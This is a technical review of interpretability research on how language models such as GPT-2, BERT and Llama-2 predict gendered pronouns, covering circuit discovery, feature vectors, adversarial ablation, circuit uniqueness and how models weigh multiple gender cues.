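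The path patching is the stronger evidence, because attention shows where a head copies from but not what it copies. In prompts like "So Sarah is", the name is both the subject and the word directly before "is", so heads 4.3 and 6.0 could be attending to names, to subjects or to the previous word. Prompts such as "So Sarah, my neighbour, is" would help separate these possibilities.

The "That person" contrast adds another uncertainty because it also picks up components that respond to any name. Neel Nanda, who judged the hackathon and is listed as an author of the report, suspected that a significant part of the circuit only detected that there was a name and that a pronoun came next. He would have used a name of the opposite gender as the contrast.

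In the hackathon version, one circuit achieved 65% of the full model's performance with 5% of the possible combinations of head and position. Nanda thought the 5% figure made the circuit look more selective than it was, since most words in the prompt probably don't matter for the task. The team also found a circuit that did better than the full model, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better explanation. A circuit can produce a larger logit difference than the model by leaving out components that favour the other pronoun but are part of the model's normal behaviour.

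Mathwin and colleagues called their circuit preliminary because they had identified only its broad structure. They said that it needed refinement and that its algorithm was still poorly understood.

Later work by Bhaskar and colleagues suggests that a small circuit found by ACDC is not necessarily the best one of its size. Their method adjusts all the edges together instead of testing them one by one. They made a larger dataset from the 1,000 most popular names for boys and for girls in 2000, and tested circuits on 378 examples that they hadn't used to find them. Their larger circuits matched the full model's predictions about as well as ACDC's did, and their very small circuits matched them better.

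### Tracing "she" minus "he" back through the weights

Even a perfect circuit of this kind would identify the components that use Sarah's gender but not how the model represents it. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) address this with Observable Propagation, which starts from a difference between outputs, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", and works backwards to find the property of an earlier vector that produces it.

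The result is a feature vector, which is a direction in the space of residual stream vectors. The further the vector at "Sarah" points in this direction, the more the component favours "she". Dunefsky and Cohan tested the method on GPT-Neo-1.3B, which is about eleven times the size of GPT-2 small. It has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and its head numbers don't correspond to those in GPT-2.

For a single attention head, the derivation takes only a few steps. Let x be the vector at the name and let a be the attention that the head pays to the name from the end of the prompt. The head's weights include a matrix, W_OV, that determines what it copies. The head therefore adds this vector to the residual stream at the end of the prompt:

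a × W_OV x

Another matrix, W_U, converts the final vector into logits. Leaving aside any later components and the rescaling before this step, the head contributes the following to the logits:

a × W_U W_OV x

To select the difference between the two pronouns, let n be a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for "she" is 1, the entry for "he" is −1 and all the others are 0. Dunefsky and Cohan call n an observable. The head's contribution to "she" minus "he" is:

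a × nᵀ W_U W_OV x = a × (y · x), where y = (W_U W_OV)ᵀ n

The vector y is the head's feature vector. For example, suppose vectors had only two dimensions, y was (1.5, −0.5), and the head's attention to the name was 0.4. If the vector for "Sarah" were (2, 1), its dot product with y would be 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and the head would add 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 to the logit difference. If the vector for "Dave" were (−1, 1), its dot product with y would be −2.0, and the head would subtract 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.8.

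The same approach works for a chain of heads. If one head copies information from the name to "is" and another copies it from "is" to the end, the feature vector at the name is:

y = (W_U W_OV(second head) W_OV(first head))ᵀ n

MLPs are harder to include because they aren't linear, so doubling their input doesn't necessarily double their output. Dunefsky and Cohan replace each MLP with a linear approximation. They calculate it at a point between a male and a female input where the MLP favours neither pronoun, because one calculated at either extreme could be misleading. They also found that LayerNorm, the rescaling step before each component, hardly changes the direction of the feature vectors.

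The method treats the attention a as fixed, so it can describe what a head would do with the name's gender, but not whether or why the head attends to the name.

### Tests on names

If a head has a long feature vector, it can have a large effect on the pronoun. Dunefsky and Cohan compared the length of each head's vector with its measured effect in path patching, using pairs of prompts with male and female names. These are the leading heads for "she" minus "he":

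| Rank | Longest feature vectors | Largest effects in path patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.11 (237.3) | 17.14 (5.00) |
| 2 | 17.14 (236.2) | 13.11 (3.05) |
| 3 | 13.11 (186.4) | 15.13 (1.20) |
| 4 | 15.13 (145.4) | 13.3 (0.58) |

Three heads appear in both lists. Head 18.11 has the longest vector but is not among the four heads with the largest effects. Dunefsky and Cohan suggest this may be because the head doesn't attend to the name, though it could change the pronoun if it did.

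They also compared "she" minus "he" with "her" minus "him", using prompts such as "This is a present for Sarah. Tomorrow, I'm gonna give it to". For each of the three shared heads, the two feature vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.935 and 0.988, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. So the heads seem to use the same information for both forms of the pronoun.

The researchers then tested how well a feature vector, derived from a path through heads 6.6, 9.1 and 13.11, predicts the model's choices. They used 100 male and 100 female names in three templates, including "Man, Sarah is so funny, isn't" and "Really, Sarah always works so hard, doesn't". The feature vector's dot product with the vector at the name accounted for about 94.5% of the variation in the difference between the model's scores for "she" and "he". A regression needed 60 training prompts to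 match this, while Observable Propagation derived the vector mainly from the model's weights.

The prompts make this close fit easier to achieve. Male and female names form two groups with very different outputs, so any direction that separates them well will account for much of the variation. A vector made by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's reached 89.9%.

### The same direction for pronouns and occupations

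Dunefsky and Cohan next looked at how a name affects the occupation the model predicts. This is the reverse of the nurse prompts, in which an occupation affects the pronoun. One of their prompts is "My friend Sarah is an excellent". They measured bias by adding the logits of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" and subtracting those of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor".

Path patching on one pair of prompts again pointed to routes that start at the name and pass through heads 6.6 and 9.1. For these routes, the feature vector for occupations had a cosine similarity of 0.966 with the vector for "she" minus "he". The similarity was 0.977 when the researchers traced both routes back through MLP 1. The occupation vector accounted for 88% of the variation in the model's occupation scores across 600 prompts. Dunefsky and Cohan conclude that the model uses the same features to choose a gendered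 pronoun and a likely occupation.

However, part of the similarity could be because both calculations pass back through the same two heads. If those heads mainly copy one type of information, the feature vectors for many different outputs could look alike. Tracing an unrelated output through the same heads would show how much of the similarity comes from them.

To check what the occupation vector responds to, the researchers ran the model on about a million tokens of ordinary text. The highest-scoring tokens were mostly women's names, such as "Catherine" and "Mary", and name endings, such as the "ine" in "Josephine". Words like "husband", "brother" and "male" scored among the lowest. This supports the view that the vector represents gender in general, since "brother" has no particular connection to any of the occupations. The sample was narrow, though, and many of the top examples appear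 to come from a travel guide to Britain.

The clearest evidence comes from changing the vector at the name. Dunefsky and Cohan paired prompts containing male names with prompts containing female names and measured how far apart the two names' vectors were along the occupation direction. Just before the attention heads in layer 6, they moved the male name's vector towards the female name's along that direction alone. Moving it by the measured distance closed only 30% of the gap in occupation scores, which shows that the model doesn't respond linearly to this direction. Moving it twice as far closed nearly all of the gap. They then made the same change in the pronoun prompts.

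| Prompts | Average occupation score | Average "she" minus "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Male names | −2.95 | −5.14 |
| Male names, moved by twice the distance | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| Female names | 5.01 | 5.04 |

After the change, the model gave male names much the same occupations as female names, but it also strongly preferred "she" for male names. Dunefsky and Cohan infer that simple corrections like this will probably damage pronoun choice whenever a model uses the same features to predict occupations and pronouns.

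The experiment shows that the direction affects both outputs, which similarity between vectors alone could not establish. But it is a severe test of debiasing, because it makes a male name resemble a female one instead of making the occupation scores neutral. It also intervenes at the name, before the model starts to predict either a pronoun or an occupation. A change in later layers, where the two tasks may use different components, could have a smaller effect on pronouns.

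## How much of the computation does a small pronoun circuit capture?

The tag-question circuit in GPT-2 small contains only a small share of the model's connections. A faithful circuit is sufficient to predict the pronoun, but it may be incomplete, meaning that other parts of the model also affect the prediction. It may also not be unique, meaning that a largely separate set of parts would work equally well.

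In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) examine sufficiency and completeness for the sentence "The princess lost her crown." They trained their own four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

### Splitting the weights into small pieces

A single attention head or MLP can do several unrelated jobs, and several heads can share one job. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore divide the model's weights instead of its heads and MLPs. A weight matrix W turns a vector x into another vector, and they approximate it by a sum of much simpler matrices called subcomponents:

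W x ≈ U₁ (V₁ · x) + U₂ (V₂ · x) + …

Each subcomponent has rank one, so it reads from a single direction, V, and writes to a single direction, U. Suppose V is (1, 0) and U is (0, 2). For the input (3, 5), the dot product with V is 3, so the subcomponent adds 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6) to the output. For the input (0, 5), it adds nothing. Similarly, a subcomponent that reads from a direction for "female" could have a large effect after "princess" and almost none after "table".

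The researchers split the model's 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 are used. A separate network estimates how important each one is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favors decompositions in which few subcomponents are important at any token and ablating the others barely changes the output. On average, 205 subcomponents are important at each token.

The decomposition is only approximate. Ablating the unimportant subcomponents by random amounts reduced the model's text prediction to about the level the original had reached after 27% of its training.

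### Random and adversarial ablation

The usual test of a circuit removes everything outside it at once, which can hide parts whose effects cancel out. In an invented example, a circuit contributes 2.0 to the logit difference between "her" and "his". Outside the circuit, subcomponent A adds 3.0 and subcomponent B subtracts 3.0.

| Test | Share of A kept | Share of B kept | "her" minus "his" |
|---|---|---|---|
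| Full model | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Remove both | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Random ablation | 60% | 40% | 2.6 |
| Adversarial ablation | 0% | 100% | −1.0 |

Random ablation keeps a random share of each subcomponent that is outside the circuit. With thousands of subcomponents, the effects of these choices tend to cancel out. Adversarial ablation instead searches for the combination of shares that makes the prediction worst, adjusting them step by step while leaving the circuit intact. In the example, it removes A and keeps B, which shows that the circuit doesn't account for everything that affects the pronoun.

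Bushnaq and colleagues give a more general reason for such a strict test. A decomposition could have a separate, made-up component for every sentence in the training data, each designed to reproduce the model's output on that sentence. If we kept only the matching component each time, the decomposition would match the model perfectly, but it would be a lookup table, and we would learn nothing from it about how the model works. The test rules this out by requiring the output to stay the same whichever unimportant components we leave in, since components made for other sentences would interfere.

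### From "princess" to "her"

To find a circuit for this one prediction, the researchers kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for the smallest set that still predicts "her" after "lost". Six subcomponents were enough when the set only had to work with everything else removed, but the search kept 150 when the set also had to work under random and adversarial ablation.

They then estimated each subcomponent's direct influence on later ones by multiplying its activation by the later subcomponent's sensitivity to it. The strongest influences on "her" come through two pathways, which appear in both circuits.

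The first pathway carries the information that a princess is female. It passes through the MLP in layer 0, the first of the four layers, at "princess". One subcomponent there is active on women's names and other words about women, but also in unrelated contexts, including scientific text. Attention in layer 3, the last layer, then copies the information from "princess" to "lost". Removing the subcomponent that writes it at "lost" changed the model's top prediction to "his".

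The second pathway starts at "lost" and runs through the layer 2 MLP. A subcomponent there responds mainly to verbs and feeds another that is important when an object pronoun is likely to come next. ("Her" is possessive in this sentence, but English uses the same form for the object.) This pathway makes a pronoun more likely, while the first favours a female one.

The attention in the first pathway may have little to do with gender. The subcomponents that determine where it copies from are active on almost every token, and Bushnaq and colleagues interpret them as part of a general mechanism for copying from the previous token. In this prompt, "princess" comes directly before "lost". In "The princess in the tower lost", the previous token would be "tower", so the model would presumably need another route.

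### What the six subcomponents leave out

The table shows the probability of "her" for each circuit. The full model's figure is 0.586.

| Circuit | Everything else removed | Random ablation | Adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | under 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are sufficient to predict "her", and they also predict it in a slightly different sentence. After "The lady lost", they give "her" a probability of 0.895 with everything else removed, but only 0.275 under random ablation.

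The six subcomponents are far from a complete circuit, however. They score higher than the full model, which suggests that something is missing, as with the tag-question circuit that did better than GPT-2 small. They don't counteract other parts of the model that favour other words, and adversarial ablation can strengthen those parts' influence until the model almost never predicts "her". Random ablation is a poor substitute for this test. The researchers also searched for a circuit that only had to withstand random ablation and found one with 14 subcomponents, but its score also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial ablation.

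Even the circuit of 150 isn't complete, because adversarial ablation lowers the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443. The search for harmful combinations ran for only four steps in these tests, and a longer search would probably do more damage. Across ordinary text, 20 steps of adversarial ablation produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's predictions, and 320 steps produced 40.2.

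Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to demand of a circuit. An adversarial search can exploit small, accidental effects in parts of the model that hardly matter in normal use. So although the collapse of the small circuit shows that the prediction of "her" also depends on what the rest of the model does, it doesn't show that every excluded subcomponent plays a meaningful role. The researchers suggest choosing a standard based on the ablations that people would realistically perform.

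We also know less about the 150 subcomponents than about the two pathways. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't try to explain the whole circuit, and their measure of influence applies only to the particular prompt. It can also underestimate the effect of a part that works through attention when attention is already so focused that small changes make little difference.

### The prince and the default pronoun

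After "The prince lost", the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The corresponding circuit has 160 subcomponents and gives "his" a probability of 0.383 under adversarial ablation. Of the 150 subcomponents in the princess circuit, 95 also appear in this one at the same token position. These shared subcomponents include the pathway from "lost" that favours a pronoun, but not the subcomponents that carry the information that a princess is female.

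Six subcomponents are again enough when everything else is removed. Four of them connect "prince" to "his", but they are less specific to gender than their counterparts in the princess circuit. They respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. The model predicted "his" on the princess prompt when it ran with only the six prince subcomponents.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to a male pronoun unless something in the text contradicts it. The full model switched to "his" when they removed the female signal, which supports this. The result with the six prince subcomponents is weaker evidence, because the researchers had selected them for producing "his" and left out the parts that carry the female signal.

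All this evidence comes from two closely matched prompts in one small model. Princesses and princes are both royal, so "princess" without its female signal may resemble "prince". Prompts such as "The student lost" and "The neighbour lost" would better test whether "his" is the default.

### Do gender circuits carry over to other prompts?

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) compared gender circuits in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Meta's Llama-2 (about 7 billion parameters) across two kinds of sentence, "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised". They used 320 professions in each and measured the total probability of male-associated words among the ten most likely next tokens. In the contrasting prompts, they replaced the profession with "broadcaster" because the models' predictions for it were the most gender-neutral.

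The edges were ranked using edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching each edge from the change in its activation and the output's sensitivity to that change. This requires only two forward passes and one backward pass, so it is much faster than testing each of Llama-2's 1.6 million edges separately.

The most important edges for the two kinds of sentence overlapped substantially in all three models. By contrast, the edges for nationality bias barely overlapped between "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so", even though the prompts mean almost the same thing. This suggests that gender circuits are relatively stable across wordings.

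The two gender sentences have a lot in common, though, including their professions and most of their grammar. Replacing "doctor" with "broadcaster" changes more than gender, so some of the shared edges may just help the model process a profession. In GPT-2 small, the highest-ranked edges run from the word embeddings to the first layer, where we would expect such general processing.

Chandna and colleagues also describe bias as highly localized, but they had to ablate up to 40% of the edges, starting with the highest-ranked, to reduce their bias measure by more than 90% in GPT-2 small and Llama-2. In GPT-2 large, they had to ablate 60% of the edges. Because the measure is the probability of certain words, it would also fall if the ablation damaged the model's predictions in general.

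A more limited intervention replaced activations only along the top edges. The models were then tested on judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable (CoLA) and on recognising names of people, places and organisations. Each cell gives the reductions for the "mistake" edges first, then for the "miracle" edges.

| Model | Edges changed | Gender bias | CoLA performance | Name recognition |
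|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 400 of 32,491 | 21.9%, 19.9% | 0.7%, 2.6% | 2.7%, 2.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 1,000 of 810,703 | 2.9%, 1.2% | 6.4%, 10.0% | 0.2%, 1.2% |
| Llama-2 | 3,000 of 1,592,881 | 28.8%, 25.0% | 5.7%, 7.1% | 6.3%, 3.9% |

In GPT-2 large, the change harmed grammatical judgement more than it reduced bias. The edges evidently have other functions too, although the amount of harm also depends on the replacement activations. For CoLA, these came from sentences in which "XYZ" replaced every noun, which alters a sentence much more than swapping one profession for another.

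The researchers report that further training changed the important edges, even when the new text was Shakespeare, unrelated to bias. The comparison they show covers only nationality prompts, so we can't tell from it whether gender edges are equally unstable.

Work on other tasks also suggests that a pronoun circuit may not be faithful on new wordings. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares variants of the same task, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. A circuit found on one variant was faithful to the other in fewer than half of the pairs tested.

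### Does GPT-2 small have a circuit just for pronouns?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, looked for circuits without contrasting prompts. They wrote five paraphrases of each prompt and calculated how the model's weights would need to change to improve its answer to each. Changes shared across the paraphrases should reflect the task rather than the wording. They then ranked attention heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to these shared changes.

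One of their 12 tasks uses prompts such as "After the long meeting, Ronald said that", where the model should predict "he". To test a ranking of heads, the researchers replaced the top heads' activations with those from the same prompt with the name "Amy". In GPT-2 small, they had to patch 20 to 40 of the 144 heads to get about 80% of the effect of patching all of them. With a refined version of edge attribution patching, 5 to 15 heads were enough. The apparent size of the circuit therefore depends on the method. Both counts also leave out the MLPs, which performed much of the computation in the tag-question circuit.

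Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small has no dedicated circuit for pronouns and instead reuses parts that serve other purposes. Their main evidence comes from two components they had identified as specialised for subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "is" after "the author" and "are" after "the authors". The signal in the directions associated with these components raised the logit difference in favour of the correct answer by 0.53 to 0.80 on the agreement tasks, 0.95 on the pronoun prompts with names, and 2.20 on prompts with stereotyped occupations.

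Reusing these parts would make sense, since both verb agreement and pronoun choice often require the model to find the subject. However, the result didn't replicate in Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads. There, the agreement components lowered the score on the pronoun prompts by 0.72, while a random set of 22 components raised it by 0.73. Neither effect was statistically significant.

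The claim that no dedicated circuit exists is also hard to assess. Zhang and colleagues group three tasks as pronoun tasks, but one of them asks for a famous person's profession. In the version of their classification that they tested for robustness, only number comparison and subject–verb agreement could count as task families, so no component could have been labelled as specialised for gendered pronouns.

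*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a similar problem across six tasks and five models. Circuits made of heads and MLPs were consistent, but removing one task's circuit reduced accuracy on another task by about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but much less consistent. A pronoun circuit made of whole heads and MLPs may therefore look consistent mainly because it contains parts that the model uses for many tasks.

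### Several circuits for the same agreement task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether circuits are unique by searching GPT-2 small for a circuit, then searching again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. One of its tasks is anaphor gender agreement, where the model should prefer "herself" to "himself" in a sentence such as "Katherine can't help herself".

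Two circuits chose the right word in 96.0% and 95.3% of cases with everything else in the model set to zero. Only 6.2% of the edges in either circuit were in both, compared with 62.1% of the heads, MLPs and other components. The circuits therefore differ much more in their connections than in their components.

The penalty explains only part of the difference. Two searches without it, which differed only in their random starting values, produced circuits that were both 97.3% accurate but shared just 21.0% of their edges. Across 20 such searches, the average circuit had 785 edges, and only 21 edges appeared in every circuit.

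Chen and colleagues argue that these alternative circuits, unlike the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found, are already active when the model runs normally. But each circuit's accuracy comes from a run with the rest of the model switched off. That accuracy shows that the circuit can do the task by itself, but it doesn't measure how much the intact model relies on the circuit.

They also offer a mathematical explanation, which assumes that each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output. GPT-2 small has so many possible combinations of edges that some very different ones should add up to nearly the same total. The totals don't need to match exactly to give the same prediction. If the logit for "herself" is 2.0 higher than the logit for "himself", it stays higher as long as each logit changes by less than 1.0.

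The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that removing edges changes the logits only slightly. Its conditions also become harder to satisfy as the number of test prompts grows, because the circuits must agree on more outputs. The experiments provide better evidence than the proof does that real circuits overlap so little.

The number of circuits that qualify depends on what they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues tested this on completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name, using the search method from Bhaskar and colleagues. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their edges when circuits only had to favour the right name, and 34.0% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The agreement circuits were tested only by removing everything else at once, which is more lenient than adversarial ablation. The six subcomponents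 for "her" passed that test but failed under adversarial ablation, so some of the alternative agreement circuits might fail too.

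## Which earlier word does a model rely on when a passage signals gender several times?

Most of the prompts so far contain a single sign of a person's gender, such as "Sarah" or "princess". Ordinary text tends to repeat the information. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) gives the example of a short biography that opens with "Ron Masak is an American actor". The next sentence begins "He began as a stage performer, and much of his work", and the model has to predict "his". By then "Ron", "actor" and "He" have all indicated a man, and any one of them would be enough. The researchers also count the surname, which makes four cues.

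### Biographies with two to six cues

The passages come from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. Amirzadeh and colleagues counted the person's first name and surname as the first two cues and used a list of gendered nouns and pronouns to find the rest. They sorted the passages by number of cues, from two to six, and used 287 test passages for each number. The model always predicts the last pronoun in the passage. The tests cover only male and female pronouns because the dataset's labels are binary.

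The researchers compared base-size versions of GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills gaps in a text. BERT sees the words on both sides of the missing pronoun, including "work is in theater", while GPT-2 sees only the words before it, ending in "much of". They also trained both models further (fine-tuning) to choose between male and female pronouns, using 505 separate passages for each number of cues.

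| Model | Text available | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | Cue with most influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Both sides of the pronoun | 86.6% | 97.8% | First (first two before fine-tuning) |
| GPT-2 | Only the words before it | 66.7% | 77.9% | Last |

Amirzadeh and colleagues attribute BERT's higher accuracy mainly to the words after the pronoun. In the example, "work" shows that a possessive such as "his" would fit, whereas "much of" could just as well be followed by "the". They examined the cues only in passages where the model predicted the right pronoun, so the results don't show which cue is responsible when a model gets the gender wrong.

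### Value zeroing

The word with the largest attention weight may not be the gender cue that most influences the model. An attention head multiplies each word's value vector (the content it can copy from that word) by an attention weight, then adds up the results, so a word with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is small.

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, introduced value zeroing to deal with this. It works as follows:

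1. Run the passage and save one layer's output at the target position. In BERT this is the gap itself, and in GPT-2 it is "of", the last word before the pronoun.
2. Set the value vector of one word, such as "Ron", to zero in every head of that layer. Leave the attention weights as they were.
3. Recompute the layer's output at the target position and measure its cosine distance from the original. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction.
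4. Repeat this for every word and every layer, and scale the scores so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a head gives a full stop a weight of 0.7 and "He" a weight of 0.3, and their value vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 2). The head's output is:

0.7 × (0.1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 2) = (0.07, 0.6)

Without the full stop, the output is (0, 0.6), which has a cosine distance of 0.007 from the original. Without "He", the output is (0.07, 0), and the distance is 0.88. After scaling, "He" gets more than 99% of the score, although it has less than a third of the attention. In a real layer, the MLP and the vector already at the target position also affect the result.

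Deleting "Ron" from the text would be simpler, but it would also change where the heads attend. Mohebbi and colleagues checked value zeroing on sentences with one relevant cue, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves", where "teenagers" determines the last word. In BERT, value zeroing identified the cue better than the other methods they tested, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

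Value zeroing can't show whether the model uses a word to choose the pronoun, because it measures only the change in a vector. It also removes everything the head copies from a word, so zeroing "actor" removes the profession along with the gender.

### Value patching

Amirzadeh and colleagues therefore added a second test, a form of activation patching that they apply only to value vectors:

1. Replace every cue in the passage with one of the opposite gender. Ron Masak becomes Amy Willinsky, "actor" becomes "actress" and "He" becomes "She". The new names have as many tokens as the old ones, so the positions still match.
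2. Run the altered passage and save its value vectors.
3. Run the original passage and record the probability of "his".
4. Run the original again, but replace one word's value vector in one layer with the saved one. The score is the drop in the probability of "his".

For example, if the probability of the correct pronoun falls from 0.80 to 0.65 when the vector for "He" is replaced, "He" scores 0.15 in that layer. Value patching leaves most of the word's other content in place, so it is a more specific test of gender than value zeroing. It also measures the effect on the model's prediction. However, it uses the probability of the correct pronoun instead of the logit difference between "his" and "her", so a drop could mean that the model has shifted towards "the" rather than "her".

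### The first cue in BERT, the last in GPT-2

Value zeroing and patching gave largely consistent results. In BERT, value zeroing showed that the earlier cues contributed most from the middle layers onwards. In passages with many cues, the first and second cues both mattered before fine-tuning, but the first dominated afterwards. Patching the first cue also reduced the fine-tuned model's confidence in the correct pronoun much more than patching the others.

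In GPT-2, the later gender cues contributed more and the first contributed least. This pattern appeared in the early layers and was strongest near the end of the network. Fine-tuning increased the contribution of the last cue, and value patching in the fine-tuned model also gave the later cues more influence.

To test whether BERT favours the first cue because it is a name, the researchers removed the surname, replaced the first name with "he" or "she" and repeated the value zeroing. Neither model's pattern changed much, so the position of the cue seems to matter more than whether it is a name or a pronoun.

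The one exception for GPT-2 was passages with only two cues, where patching the first had a larger effect than patching the second. Those cues are the first name and the surname, and Amirzadeh and colleagues point out that a surname doesn't indicate gender unless the model has memorised facts about the person. The same objection applies to the longer passages, since they all count the surname as a cue. Without the surname, the Ron Masak passage has three cues that could each settle the pronoun.

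The averages also hide differences between passages, and a model that prefers one cue can still use the others. In one passage with four cues, value zeroing showed GPT-2 using the first cue as well as the last. In a value patching example, replacing any of the four cues changed both models' confidence.

### Does the direction of reading explain the difference?

GPT-2 reads only from left to right, so its vector at "Ron" can't contain anything from "actor" or "He". Its vector at "He" can contain information from all three words, because attention heads may have copied the earlier cues there. In BERT, every word can receive information from every other word, so the vector at "Ron" can also combine gender cues from all three.

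This would explain why the first cue is less useful to GPT-2 than to BERT, but Amirzadeh and colleagues didn't test it. It doesn't explain why BERT relies most on the first cue, since a later cue could collect the same information. Perhaps BERT has learned that the opening words of a text often introduce its subject. The comparison involves only one model of each kind, and the two also differ in their training task and training data.

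*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that restricting a model to reading left to right biases its attention towards earlier positions, because information from early words spreads through more of the later ones. Common position encodings counteract this bias by weakening attention over distance. According to *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), experiments have found biases towards both early and late words. GPT-2's reliance on the last cue therefore needs a further explanation, such as the distance between the words or the information that has built up at the last cue.

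Value patching can't separate a word's own contribution from information copied from earlier words. The altered passage changes every cue at once, so "She" comes after "Amy" and "actress". In the first layer, the value vector for "She" depends only on that word and its position. In later layers, it may also contain gender information from those two words, so patching it into the original passage could transfer the effect of all three cues. An altered passage that changes only "He" to "She" would give a better estimate of what the last cue contributes by itself.

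A model might also store gender at a word that isn't a cue, as GPT-2 small does at "is" in the tag questions. Amirzadeh and colleagues compare the cues with the average score of all the other words, so their comparison could miss it if "began" carried Ron's gender.

The last cue is usually also the closest to the pronoun, so adding neutral text between them would help show whether GPT-2 prefers the last cue or just a nearby one. All the cues in these biographies are meant to describe the same person, so either preference should give the right answer. When a passage describes two people, a preference for the most recent pronoun can cause errors, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes.

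### Does this extend to long texts?

The causal evidence on how models choose among several gender cues for one person appears to come only from short passages like these. Studies of longer texts either measure only the model's output or test a different kind of reference.

*ProText* (2026), a benchmark of misgendering in long-form texts, falls into the first group. Models misgendered people in less than 5% of cases when the input contained explicit gendered pronouns. When it contained "they" or no pronouns, they often added gendered pronouns that matched stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse. Explicit pronouns clearly help, but these results don't show whether the first pronoun, the last or all of them matter.

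*Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well GPT-2's word probabilities predict people's reading times when the model has up to 1,023 tokens of preceding text. People tend to read unexpected words more slowly. The predictions were best when GPT-2 had roughly the previous 500 to 1,000 tokens. The researchers then replaced every person or thing mentioned more than once with a pronoun. In one story, a buffalo hunter and another character both became "he", so the text no longer made clear who was who.

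With the longest available context, this reduced the predictive power of GPT-2 small by 16.5% to 42.4%, depending on the dataset and the measure of reading time. For comparison, the researchers replaced people and things mentioned only once, which changed a similar number of tokens. The loss was usually smaller, except on Provo, a dataset of texts averaging about 60 tokens, where the two changes had similar effects. The 16.5% figure comes from Provo, so it isn't good evidence of long-range reference.

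The results for the longer texts suggest that GPT-2 uses information about who or what the text mentioned earlier, including in previous sentences. But the experiment changes the input, not the model's components, includes objects as well as people, and measures fit to human reading times rather than pronoun choice.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, did look inside models, using lists that pair people with things. Their prompts contain names but no pronouns. This is a simplified version of one pair of prompts:

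| Prompt | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim |
| Contrast | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann |

The model has to name what the person loves. The researchers took the vector at the end of the contrast prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it into the original run. The model should then output "jam", from the second pair, if the vector encodes the pair's position, "ale" if it encodes Ann's name, and "pie" if it points directly to the answer.

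The researchers found all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 groups, the smallest Gemma 2 model relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, position explained only about 20% of its answers, and it relied more on the name or the direct pointer. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

A model might have similar trouble using position to find a person introduced in the middle of a long text. But a pronoun narrows down the candidates less than a name does, because "he" could refer to any man in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also ran a test with up to 10,000 tokens of filler text, but it used objects in boxes instead of people.

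Research on heads that retrieve distant text leaves the same gap. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieval heads as a small group, typically under 5% of a model's heads, that attend to an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to produce. Such a head could help the model repeat an earlier "his", but a head that carries gender from "Ron" to "his" wouldn't meet the definition because the words differ. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) makes the related criticism that looking only for copying can miss heads that retrieve information by meaning.

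The heads that matter for pronouns might also change with the distance to the gender cue. *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* (Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues, 2025) found that some heads switch between attending to nearby and distant text depending on the word they are processing. A head that gets gender from a nearby "He" might attend further back when the last cue is thousands of tokens away. The experiments covered long-document tasks, arithmetic and programming, but not pronouns.

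## How does a model decide whom an ambiguous pronoun refers to?

All the gender cues in the Ron Masak biography describe one man. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", both people are men, so gender can't identify who "he" is. The model might instead use an attention head that attends from the pronoun to the right person. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found a head in BERT that often does this.

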